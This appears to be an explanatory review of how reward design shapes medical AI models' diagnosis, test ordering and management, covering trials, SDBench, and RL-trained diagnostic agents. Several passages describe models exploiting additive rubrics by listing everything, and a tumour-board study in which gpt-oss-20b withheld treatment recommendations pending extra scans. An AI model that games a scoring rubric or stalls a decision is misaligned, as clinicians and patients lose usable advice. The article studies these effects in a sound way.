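### How a model could learn management without a reward for it

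A model learns a lot about managing patients from medical text before anyone rewards it for a diagnosis. Guidelines, textbooks and case reports describe what doctors do once they suspect or know the disease. To predict the next word after "She had bacterial meningitis, so the doctors gave her", for example, a model has to learn which drugs treat meningitis.

Training on diagnoses might also improve this skill indirectly. A model that learns to check each finding against several possible diseases could check a treatment against a patient's other illnesses in the same way.

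On this view, models that diagnose better should also manage patients better. If rewarding diagnosis harms management instead, management should lag further behind diagnosis in models trained heavily on correct final answers.

### Marking decisions that have no single right answer

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) tested 92 American doctors for an hour each on five written cases based on real patients. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as medical websites, and the other half to use only those resources.

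The cases came from a podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer. Two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team agreed on a rubric for each case. The rubric gave points for every answer the group thought reasonable. A score of 40% was therefore neither a pass nor a fail, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024).

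Goh and colleagues published one case in full. A 72-year-old woman has emergency surgery for a burst gallbladder. The next day, her heart monitor shows three short runs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause clots and strokes. On the fourth day she has a two-hour episode. The rubric had 23 points:

| Question | Points | Answers that earned points |
|---|---|---|
| Does she need more tests or treatment on day 1? | 4 | A low-dose blood thinner, a thyroid test, a heart ultrasound, a check of her blood salts |
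| Should she start a full-dose blood thinner on day 4, and what matters to the decision? | 9 | "Yes", her own preferences, her stroke risk score, her bleeding risk |
| Which blood thinner? | 3 | Apixaban or a similar drug |
| Should she go home with a heart monitor, and how would you use the results? | 7 | "Yes", the monitor's cost, using the results to decide whether she still needs the blood thinner |

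One doctor scored 21 and another scored 8. The second doctor decided against the blood thinner because of the recent surgery and the short episodes, and lost 2 points for that decision. The doctor lost another 13 points for leaving out tests and considerations.

Across the five cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and doctors without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Doctors who used it spent about two minutes longer on each case.

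Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same cases to o1-preview, an early version of a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Two doctors marked its answers with the same rubrics. The median scores were:

| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
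| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Doctors with their usual resources | 34% |

The model also did well at choosing tests. Brodeur and colleagues asked it which test to order next in 136 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences. Two doctors judged that it chose the correct test in 87.5% of cases and a helpful one in another 11%.

### How much the marking favoured the model

The rubrics gave points for good suggestions but deducted none for bad ones. In its published answer to the atrial fibrillation case, GPT-4 referred to the woman's stage 2 kidney disease, which the case doesn't mention, and lost no points for it.

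The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this favours a model that lists everything. Another rubric offered 19 points for investigating a patient's weight loss, spread over 22 possible items. A CT scan of the abdomen earned 1 point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food. In the experiment on choosing tests, the doctors rated one of o1-preview's plans "helpful" although it contained more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The patient turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel.

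Longer answers scored better in the original trial, by about 0.3 percentage points per 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. But o1-preview beat the doctors who worked without GPT-4 by about 48 points. At the same rate, length alone would explain that lead only if o1-preview's answers were about 16,000 characters longer per case, or roughly 2,500 words. Length therefore probably explains only part of the lead, although the rate could differ for a model that lists every possibility.

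The comparison with doctors has other weaknesses. The doctors' scores came from the earlier trial, where different people marked the answers. The doctors also received each case in sections and could not change an answer after reading the next section, whereas GPT-4's published prompt contained the whole case. Brodeur and colleagues used the same prompt for o1-preview, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). In the audit, models made worse decisions when they could see later results, but a rubric like this one might not detect that.

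Written cases also make management easier because their questions show when a decision is due, as in "Would you recommend that she start a blood thinner?" On a ward, somebody has to notice this without being asked, and the most common failure in the audit's hospital cases was leaving out a time-critical action.

These differences help explain why o1-preview scored 89% while the audit found that even newer models often made unsafe decisions. The audit's raters judged each decision by its worst part. An answer with 20 sensible suggestions and one dangerous drug could score close to full marks on a rubric that only adds points, but still count as potentially unsafe in the audit.

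Goh and colleagues rated the doctors' answers separately for harm and judged that 7.7% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from doctors without it. GPT-4 made the answers more complete but did not clearly change how safe they were.

Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1 on the records of 76 real emergency patients, which avoids some of the problems with written cases. At triage, it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced doctors. The experiment scored only diagnoses, though the researchers point out that emergency doctors are often more concerned with triage, disposition and immediate management.

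### Models that managed better than they listed possible diagnoses

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the models worked through the differential diagnosis (the diseases that could explain the symptoms), then tests, the final diagnosis and management. At each step they had to pick all the correct options from a list. Medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

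The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Management and testing fell in between. In a statistical model, accuracy on management was about 8 percentage points lower than on the final diagnosis but 13 points higher than on the differential.

The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is because a response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. If a question had 10 options, a model that classified each one independently with 85% accuracy would get them all right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. Overall accuracy in the study was between 81% and 90%.

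This pattern only partly fits the idea that models rewarded for diagnosis lag in management. Final diagnosis was the strongest skill, but the weakest was also part of diagnosis. If trainers' neglect of management were the main problem, management should have been the weakest.

A diagnosis-only reward doesn't score the differential diagnosis either, so the weak differentials that Rao and colleagues found could reflect a different harm from such rewards. They argue that the models settle on a single answer too early, and warn that benchmarks rewarding only correct final answers could reinforce this. But the models that developers had optimised to reason towards a correct final output scored better overall than the others, and both older and newer models were weak at differentials. Rewards for final answers are therefore less likely to have created the problem, though they may have done little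 to fix it.

The order of the questions may also have helped the models with management. The differential diagnosis came first, when the models had the least information, and the management questions came after the examination findings and test results. But a doctor treating suspected meningitis also has to make management decisions at that early stage. The cases are also on a public website, so the models may have seen them during training.

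### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a language model into its electronic records. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians consulted GPT-4o through this tool. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but in 7.8% it included something potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable drug. The reviewers considered the safety concern major in 2.5% of visits. They also had concerns about 37% of the clinicians' own first notes, although those notes may have been unfinished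 when the clinician asked for advice.

This is better evidence of management skill than a written exam, because the patients were real and the notes were often incomplete. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases of harmful advice, they found that the model had often endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes rather than proposing a new one.

Clinicians were not very selective in using the advice. In 67 of the 115 visits where the model gave harmful advice, they adopted at least part of it. In 362 other visits, they continued with a potentially harmful plan although the model had given helpful guidance. The reviewers found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

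*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised trial by the same research group. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
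|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Correct antibiotic use | | | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Incorrect antimalarial prescribing | | | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds ratio is below 1 because it adjusts for differences between clinics and clinicians. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The prescribing results are even less precise, and for antimalarials the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction.

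The tool clearly improved the written treatment plans. It also reduced spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, but it did not clearly change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure, or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. This resembles the know-do gap among doctors, whose written answers were much better than their care.

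One reason may be that clinicians often ignored the tool. Reviewers examined 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those visits and partly in another 57%. The trial therefore measured how clinicians performed with advice they could overrule. A model that acted on its own advice might have had a larger effect, good or bad.

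Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so a benefit is hard to detect. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to find a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths.

### Ten models and the doctors on a South African ward

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' diagnoses with those that doctors had recorded at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received each patient's notes, laboratory results and scans. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a reference diagnosis for each. Three language models then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for safety.

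All ten models scored higher than the ward doctors on both. Depending on the model, 10% to 18% of answers had a low safety score, meaning major or critical harm was likely. For the ward's diagnoses, the share was 20% in a roughly random set of 139 cases and 23% in 161 cases that the researchers chose because the models and the ward disagreed most.

These results are encouraging for diagnosis, but the safety score is weak evidence about management. Nobody asked the models for treatment orders or a disposition. The jury saw only a diagnostic answer and the specialists' reference answer, and estimated what might happen if doctors treated the patient for the wrong disease.

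The percentages also depend on the jury, which was about one point stricter than the specialists. After the researchers corrected for this and applied a stricter definition of danger, fewer than 3% of answers counted as severe risks for both the models and the ward. The models also benefited from tests the ward doctors had already chosen, and did not have to work at the pace of a busy hospital.

### Other rewards in these models' training

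None of these studies tested a model rewarded only for diagnosis. Most of the models were general-purpose, and developers usually train such models partly on human preferences. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters may prefer an answer because it recommends a sensible treatment, asks what the patient wants or tells someone to go to hospital, so this training can reward management even if nobody designed it to.

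Goh and colleagues think this training may have taught GPT-4 to show empathy, because raters favoured empathetic, patient-centred replies. In their trial, doctors with GPT-4 more often wrote answers that showed empathy towards patients and colleagues. If they are right, some of the management skill came from a reward, and a developer who trained a model only on diagnoses could not count on getting it.

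On the same five cases, GPT-4 scored 42% and o1-preview scored 89%, which is the strongest evidence that management can improve without being rewarded directly. Reinforcement learning on reasoning clearly did not ruin o1-preview's written management plans, and it may have improved them. But the two models differed in more than this training, and OpenAI has not published the full set of rewards it used for o1, some of which may have been for medical advice itself.

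## Microsoft's diagnosis benchmark: test costs counted, treatment and time left out

When o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for a single patient, their cost didn't count against it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft, introduced the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which measures whether the final diagnosis is right and estimates the cost of reaching it, including tests. The researchers used SDBench only to evaluate models, but a developer could turn the same two measurements into a training reward.

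### How a case runs

The researchers took 304 consecutive case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn. Each case runs in five steps:

1. A doctor or an AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, who did not improve on antibiotics.
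2. The participant chooses one of three actions: ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, answers each question and supplies each test result. It refuses vague requests, so a participant has to name a particular test instead of ordering "blood work".
4. The participant repeats steps 2 and 3 until ready to give a diagnosis, which ends the case.
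5. An LLM judge scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and another program adds up the costs. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

Participants often asked for results that the journal had not published. At first the gatekeeper replied "not available", but this hinted that the request would not help them reach the diagnosis. So Nori and colleagues had it invent plausible results that fitted the rest of the case, without revealing that they were invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

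Unlike the AI systems in the audit, SDBench participants see only the results they request, so a poor workup is more likely to lead to a wrong diagnosis.

A program prices each test by matching it to the billing codes that American hospitals use, then looking up those codes in one large health system's 2023 price list. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated prices for the rest. Each visit to the doctor adds $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions until the participant orders a test.

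### Accuracy and cost in 2025

The preprint also introduced the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the panel's work. The main results were:

| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
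|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table used o3. The version with a budget was slightly more accurate than o3 alone and cost about 70% less.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

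The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists, and they could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Nori et al. banned searching because the published answers are online. The doctors also attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the models' figures cover all 304.

### The 2026 version

*Science* published a new version of the study in October 2026, in which some doctors could use textbooks and online references. They diagnosed 36% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 83% for MAI-DxO, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). MAI-DxO's accuracy had hardly changed since 2025, but it was now a little over twice that of the doctors with references, down from about four times the doctors' accuracy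 in the earlier version.

The researchers also added more typical cases from an emergency department, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. This partly answers the objection that the system had shown its ability only on rare, difficult cases.

EconoTimes reports that a version of MAI-DxO designed to save money diagnosed 81% of the journal cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts MAI-DxO's cost at a third to a half of the doctors'. The saving was much smaller in 2025, when the version with a budget was 19% cheaper than the doctors. The costs are list prices for simulated tests, so they don't show what a hospital would save.

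### Why free tests lead to exhaustive workups

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. Applied to diagnosis, the argument is short. Without a test, the best strategy is to name the most probable disease, and the chance of being right is that disease's probability. With a test, the best strategy is to name the most probable disease given the result. Averaged over the possible results r,

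sum of P(r) × (highest probability of any disease, given r) ≥ highest probability of any disease before the test.

Having a test result can't lower the expected chance of a correct diagnosis, because the decision-maker could always ignore the result and keep the original answer. The chance stays the same only when no result would change the answer. A diagnosis-only reward therefore favours every test that might improve the diagnosis and gives no reason to order or avoid the others.

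Suppose a patient with swollen lymph nodes has either sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease (70% likely), or lymphoma, a cancer (30%). Three tests can help tell them apart. Whichever disease the patient has, the blood test is right 80% of the time, the scan 90% and the biopsy 95%, and their errors are independent. A trainer might reduce the AI's reward by 0.01 if it orders the blood test, 0.05 for the scan and 0.10 for the biopsy. All these numbers are invented.

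| Policy | Patients who have a biopsy | Average reward, free tests | Average reward, priced tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Blood test | 0% | 0.800 | 0.790 |
| Blood test and scan | 0% | 0.902 | 0.842 |
| Both, then a biopsy if they disagree | 26% | 0.967 | 0.881 |
| All three tests for everyone | 100% | 0.970 | 0.810 |

When tests are free, the last policy scores highest, beating the fourth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. For 51% of patients, the blood test and scan both point to sarcoidosis and even a contrary biopsy result wouldn't change the diagnosis, but ordering the biopsy doesn't lower a model's score. When tests are priced, the fourth policy scores highest, and it orders about three-quarters fewer biopsies than the last.

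In the 2025 results, combining several panels instead of using one panel with a budget raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and added $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. A diagnosis-only reward would favour the combined panels regardless of cost. If the reward also counted test costs, the choice would depend on how much the trainer valued a correct diagnosis.

Good's result describes the best possible policy, which a real model may not learn. GRPO compares small groups of attempts, so it could easily miss an advantage of a quarter of a percentage point. A model might also run out of turns, or do worse with more information because it misreads a long list of results.

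### Whether current models order too many tests

Among the models that Nori and colleagues ran without the orchestrator, those that spent more on tests tended to be more accurate. The researchers think stronger models consider more diseases and order the tests needed to distinguish them, while weaker models spend less because they never consider the right disease.

But o3's spending isn't good evidence that rewarding correct answers causes excessive testing. The researchers instructed it to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention prices. MAI-DxO used the same model with different instructions and spent far less, so much of the excess came from how the researchers set up the task.

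Some evidence outside SDBench also suggests that models order more than doctors do. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those the doctors chose.

An emergency department simulation had the opposite result. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that built *MedCaseReasoning*) started from 9,302 real admissions for chest pain at a Boston hospital. An agent receives the patient's history and first measurements, then orders examinations and tests one at a time and is shown the price of each. It must give a diagnosis after at most 20 steps.

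Ten models each attempted 400 of the cases. Four Chinese emergency doctors attempted cases from the same set, and the researchers discarded their hastiest answers. On the 307 cases that remained, the doctors and three of the models did as follows:

| Participant | Average diagnosis score (1 to 5) | Cost per case | Time-critical diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.41 | $105 | 24.8% |
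| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.21 | $379 | 22.4% |
| Lingshu-32B (a medical model) | 2.68 | $123 | 49.6% |
| Doctors | 2.70 | $613 | 33.6% |

The most accurate model also had the lowest testing costs, and the doctors had the highest. Wu and colleagues attribute the doctors' costs to defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests to protect themselves. The doctors also read machine-translated records in an unfamiliar program, so their scores may understate their ability.

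Some of the models' errors came from too little testing. When they missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of the three blood tests for heart damage in the record. They also missed blood clots in the lung and tears in the aorta because they stopped before ordering the CT scan that would have shown them. Charging for tests would not correct these errors, and a high price could make them more common.

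Other models spent money on tests that gave no information. When the real doctors had never done a test, the simulation reported that no result was available but still charged for it. Several models, especially the medical ones, ordered the same missing test repeatedly until they reached the step limit.

### What a price leaves out

Nori and colleagues argue that cost is a useful proxy for several burdens, because expensive tests are often also invasive or slow. If cost weren't counted, they argue, a system could order scans and biopsies indiscriminately. Harsha Nori made a similar point in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), saying the team also measures "how judiciously and carefully it goes through a diagnostic work-up".

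Counting test costs improves on rewarding only the final diagnosis. But according to the preprint, a practical system must also account for the risk and discomfort of tests, how long patients wait for them, and delays in results when someone is acutely ill.

Delay is the clearest gap, because SDBench returns test results at once. A bacterial culture is usually much cheaper than a CT scan, but it takes a day or more, while the scan can take minutes. A reward that penalises only spending could therefore favour the slower test in an emergency. Each visit costs $300, and asking more questions after a test starts a new visit, which slightly discourages long workups. But the charge is the same whether the next visit is an hour or a month later.

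Complications don't follow price closely either. If one in 100 biopsies in the lymph node example caused serious bleeding, testing everyone would injure 10 of every 1,000 patients. Testing only those with conflicting results would injure between two and three. Testing everyone would injure seven or eight more patients and produce between two and three more correct diagnoses. A penalty based on the hospital's bill might not be large enough to prevent that extra testing.

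Tests can also raise false alarms. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Scans can also reveal incidental findings, such as a small lump in the lung that would never have caused trouble. Doctors may then order more scans or a biopsy to check them. SDBench stops adding up costs when the participant gives a diagnosis, so it leaves out any later tests. The gatekeeper's invented results also fit the patient's illness, so they probably contain fewer misleading abnormalities than real ones would.

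### Treatment appears only in the judge's rules

The judge's score depends partly on whether an error would affect the patient's care. A diagnosis with a minor omission scores 4, and so counts as correct, if "overall management would remain largely unchanged". A diagnosis scores only 3 if the error would alter the workup or the patient's outlook.

Doctors who graded 112 of the diagnoses mostly agreed with the judge. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 on the human doctors' answers, both much higher than the agreement about harm in the audit.

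The judge's score takes into account how a doctor would manage a patient with that diagnosis, but not how the participant would. SDBench has no action for starting a drug, admitting the patient or arranging a follow-up visit. The practitioners in Bihar who diagnosed diarrhoea correctly and then added unnecessary drugs would have received full marks.

A participant also can't start treatment on suspicion while continuing the workup. If a patient's probability of meningitis is high enough to justify treatment, the only way to act on the urgency is to give a diagnosis early, which ends the case and risks a lower score. Under a diagnosis-only reward, a model would score better by ordering more tests first.

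The chest-pain simulation has the same limitation, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In 211 of the 4,000 attempts, some models requested things the simulation could not do. Most of these requests were for management, such as giving treatment, calling a specialist or waiting to repeat a measurement. The others were mainly for heart tests that the simulation didn't offer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models were behaving as if they were managing the patient.

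These requests appeared in only about 5% of attempts, so they don't show that the models would manage patients well. But with chest pain, it often makes sense to wait and repeat a measurement. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, and a rising level can reveal a heart attack that the first test missed. If a trainer rewarded only the diagnosis in this simulation, a request for treatment would use up a step and earn no reward, so models might stop making such requests.

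### Patients who never become published cases

Doctors eventually identified what was wrong with every patient in the 304 cases from the journal's conferences. Nori and colleagues point out that none involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often a system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

Published cases also leave out patients for whom waiting was the right decision. Someone whose tiredness or cough disappears after two weeks may never get a firm diagnosis, and no journal would publish the case as a diagnostic challenge. Stopping tests early often spares patients in a clinic an unnecessary workup, but in a collection of solved cases it can only lead to a missed disease.

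Suppose a correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1, and an extensive workup raises the chance of identifying a serious disease from 40% to 80% but carries a penalty of 0.1. In a collection where every patient has such a disease, the workup raises the average reward by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. In a clinic where one patient in 100 with the same symptoms has it, and "nothing serious" is the right answer for the others, the workup adds only 0.004 before the 0.1 penalty. A model trained on the collection would order far too many workups in the clinic, despite the penalty.

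The emergency department cases in the 2026 version should reduce this problem, because they are closer to everyday medicine. Microsoft also plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Reuters, the study will test MAI-DxO on triaging patients in emergency department waiting rooms, which SDBench doesn't score.

### A model that asked for another scan

In cancer care, a request for more tests can replace a treatment decision. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on 17 patients at a German hospital. The specialists on a tumour board, who meet to agree on treatment plans, discussed each patient before reading the models' recommendations.

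| Recommendation | Tumour board | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment aimed at a cure | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Palliative treatment, to control the disease and its symptoms | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| No clear treatment, more tests instead | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The larger model, gpt-oss-20b, never recommended palliative treatment. It mentioned a PET-CT, a whole-body scan that can show where a cancer has spread, for 13 of the 17 patients. For five of them, its answer required the scan before it would recommend anything else. The board recommended the scan for one patient, and another patient had already had one. Some board members complained that the model should have explained what to do for each possible result, so that treatment could start sooner. Buhr and colleagues also note that extra scans expose patients to radiation.

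They attribute this behaviour to training that rewards models for reducing uncertainty and protecting patients, but they did not test that explanation. The other model rarely requested the scan, so not all language models behave this way. The study also included only two palliative patients, too few to show how often gpt-oss-20b would fail to recommend palliative care. In the chest-pain simulation, its median cost was the highest of the ten models when they worked from text alone, but only by a few dollars.

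Requests for more information were sometimes useful. For one patient, gemma-3-12b flagged an unexpected CT finding that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation.

Board members flagged potentially hazardous information in 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss-20b's answers, compared with 27% for gemma-3-12b. One possible reason is that requesting another scan looks less dangerous than giving a specific but mistaken treatment plan. If so, a reward based on such ratings could also encourage a model to keep ordering tests, unless the raters counted the harm from delay.

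## AI agents trained with rewards for diagnosis: what happened to test ordering

Microsoft's benchmark measured finished systems, so it couldn't show how a reward changes the way a model orders tests. Five research groups have trained agents that order tests and then name a disease:

- Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained DiagAgent on records from MIMIC-IV, the American hospital database. At each turn it orders an examination or gives a final diagnosis. A second model, DiagGym, learned from 114,239 patient records to write plausible results for any test.
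- Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, built LA-CDM from the records of 2,400 patients with one of four causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis. It can request a physical examination, four kinds of imaging and seven laboratory panels, or name one of the four diseases.
- Li, Shung and Stadie, in *Learning What Matters*, developed a training method called SIFT. They used 175 patients with three of the same four diseases and 187 published cases of mostly rare digestive and liver diseases. The agent can propose any test in its own words and has up to seven turns.
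- Hsu and colleagues trained MedAction on 2,896 published case reports. It can order one test per turn for up to eight turns.
- Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, used published cases of rare diseases. Their agent interviews the patient, chooses from 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consults specialists and searches the medical literature. A case typically takes 20 to 30 decisions and ends when the agent gives a diagnosis or defers to a human.

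### What each reward counts

In the formulas below, D is the reward for the diagnosis, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| System | Main reward |
|---|---|
| DiagAgent | λ₁D + λ₂ × (relevance of the tests) + λ₃ × (credit for using few turns) |
| LA-CDM | D − (total price of the tests) |
| SIFT | (F + 0.5) × D − 0.05 × (turns used / turns allowed) |
| MedAction | D + min(test credit, 0.4) − 0.02 × (repetition) + 0.1 × (correct format) |
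| TrustMed-RL | D × (0.10 + 0.90√c) |

The λs in DiagAgent's reward are weights that the researchers chose.

In LA-CDM, a wrong diagnosis or an answer in the wrong format earns a fixed negative reward. The researchers scaled the hospital's prices so that ordering every test would cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis. On this scale, a CT scan subtracts 13% of that reward, an MRI scan 49% and a complete blood count less than 1%.

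LA-CDM also states its confidence, c, in its current best guess. Separate training rounds reward it with log(c) if the guess is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the model's guesses are right 60% of the time. Before rescaling, a stated confidence of 90% would earn −0.98 on average and a stated confidence of 60% would earn −0.67, so the reward is higher when stated confidence matches accuracy. This training is meant to help the agent judge when it knows enough to stop ordering tests.

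F in SIFT's formula is the share of important facts that the agent uncovered. Before training, a language model given the confirmed diagnosis assigns every fact in the record a weight from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). F is the total weight of the facts the agent found divided by the total weight of all the facts. In one of the four training runs, the agent also received 0.2 × F when its diagnosis was wrong. The agent loses 0.3 for a malformed answer.

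In TrustMed-RL, the reward for a correct diagnosis depends on the share of the case's imaging records for which the agent obtained a specialist's report. The reward is 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with reports on a quarter of the records and 1.00 with reports on all of them. The agent also loses 0.01 for each badly formatted action.

### Shorter workups without a price on tests

Two groups, Qiu and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues, trained a version of their agent with a reward for the diagnosis and no credit for choosing good tests. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a similar version, without test prices. The main comparisons for SIFT and TrustMed-RL don't include a version like this.

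Qiu and colleagues first taught each model to imitate example workups, then continued training under different rewards. A small Qwen model had these results on 750 hospital cases:

| Training | Turns per case | Model's tests that matched the reference workup | Reference tests that the model ordered | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 8.4 | 33% | 47% | 36% |
| Then a reward for the diagnosis | 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 60% |
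| Then rewards for the diagnosis and the tests | 5.5 | 46% | 47% | 61% |

The reference workups, which come from the patients' records, averaged five tests and a diagnosis, or about six turns. The model took more turns than that after imitation training, and fewer after training with rewards for the diagnosis. A Llama model changed in the same way, from 9.0 turns to 5.2.

This experiment is the most direct evidence on whether diagnosis-only rewards cause excessive testing. The models learned to stop testing early and made the correct diagnosis much more often, even though an ideal decision-maker should tend towards an exhaustive workup when tests carry no penalty.

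Two features of the experiment may have shortened the workups. DiagAgent's full reward includes a term for using few turns, and the comparison doesn't list that term separately, so it may have been active in both versions. DiagGym also has access to the confirmed diagnosis when it generates a test result. Its results may therefore point to the disease more clearly than real ones, in which case an agent would need fewer tests.

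The shorter workups left out more of the tests in the patients' records. Some of those tests were probably unnecessary, but others may have mattered for treatment, such as a kidney test before choosing a drug dose. When the reward also included credit for relevant tests, the agents ordered many of the missing ones. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

LA-CDM's test bills also fell when tests were free:

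| Version | Average accuracy across the four diseases | Test costs per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Trained without test prices | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| Trained with test prices | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| A separate model given every available result | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Training without prices cut spending by $94 per patient, and adding prices cut it by another $132 with little change in accuracy. These figures measure only spending, so the agent may have switched to cheaper tests instead of ordering fewer.

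The last row suggests that the agent trained without prices ordered too few tests to maximize its reward. A model that read all the available results was right about 10 percentage points more often. That model was trained differently, on labelled examples, so the extra results may not explain the whole gap. Long workups were also risky even when tests were free, because a case ended in failure if the agent wrote too much text.

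Penalties for ordering tests can also discourage useful ones. When the researchers deducted 10 points for each complete blood count, far more than a correct diagnosis earned, the share of patients who had the test fell from 19.2% to 2.5%, and the diagnoses became less accurate.

### The claim that accuracy rewards cause indiscriminate testing

By contrast, Li and colleagues argue that a reward for final accuracy gives an agent no information about which findings mattered, so the agent collects everything it can.

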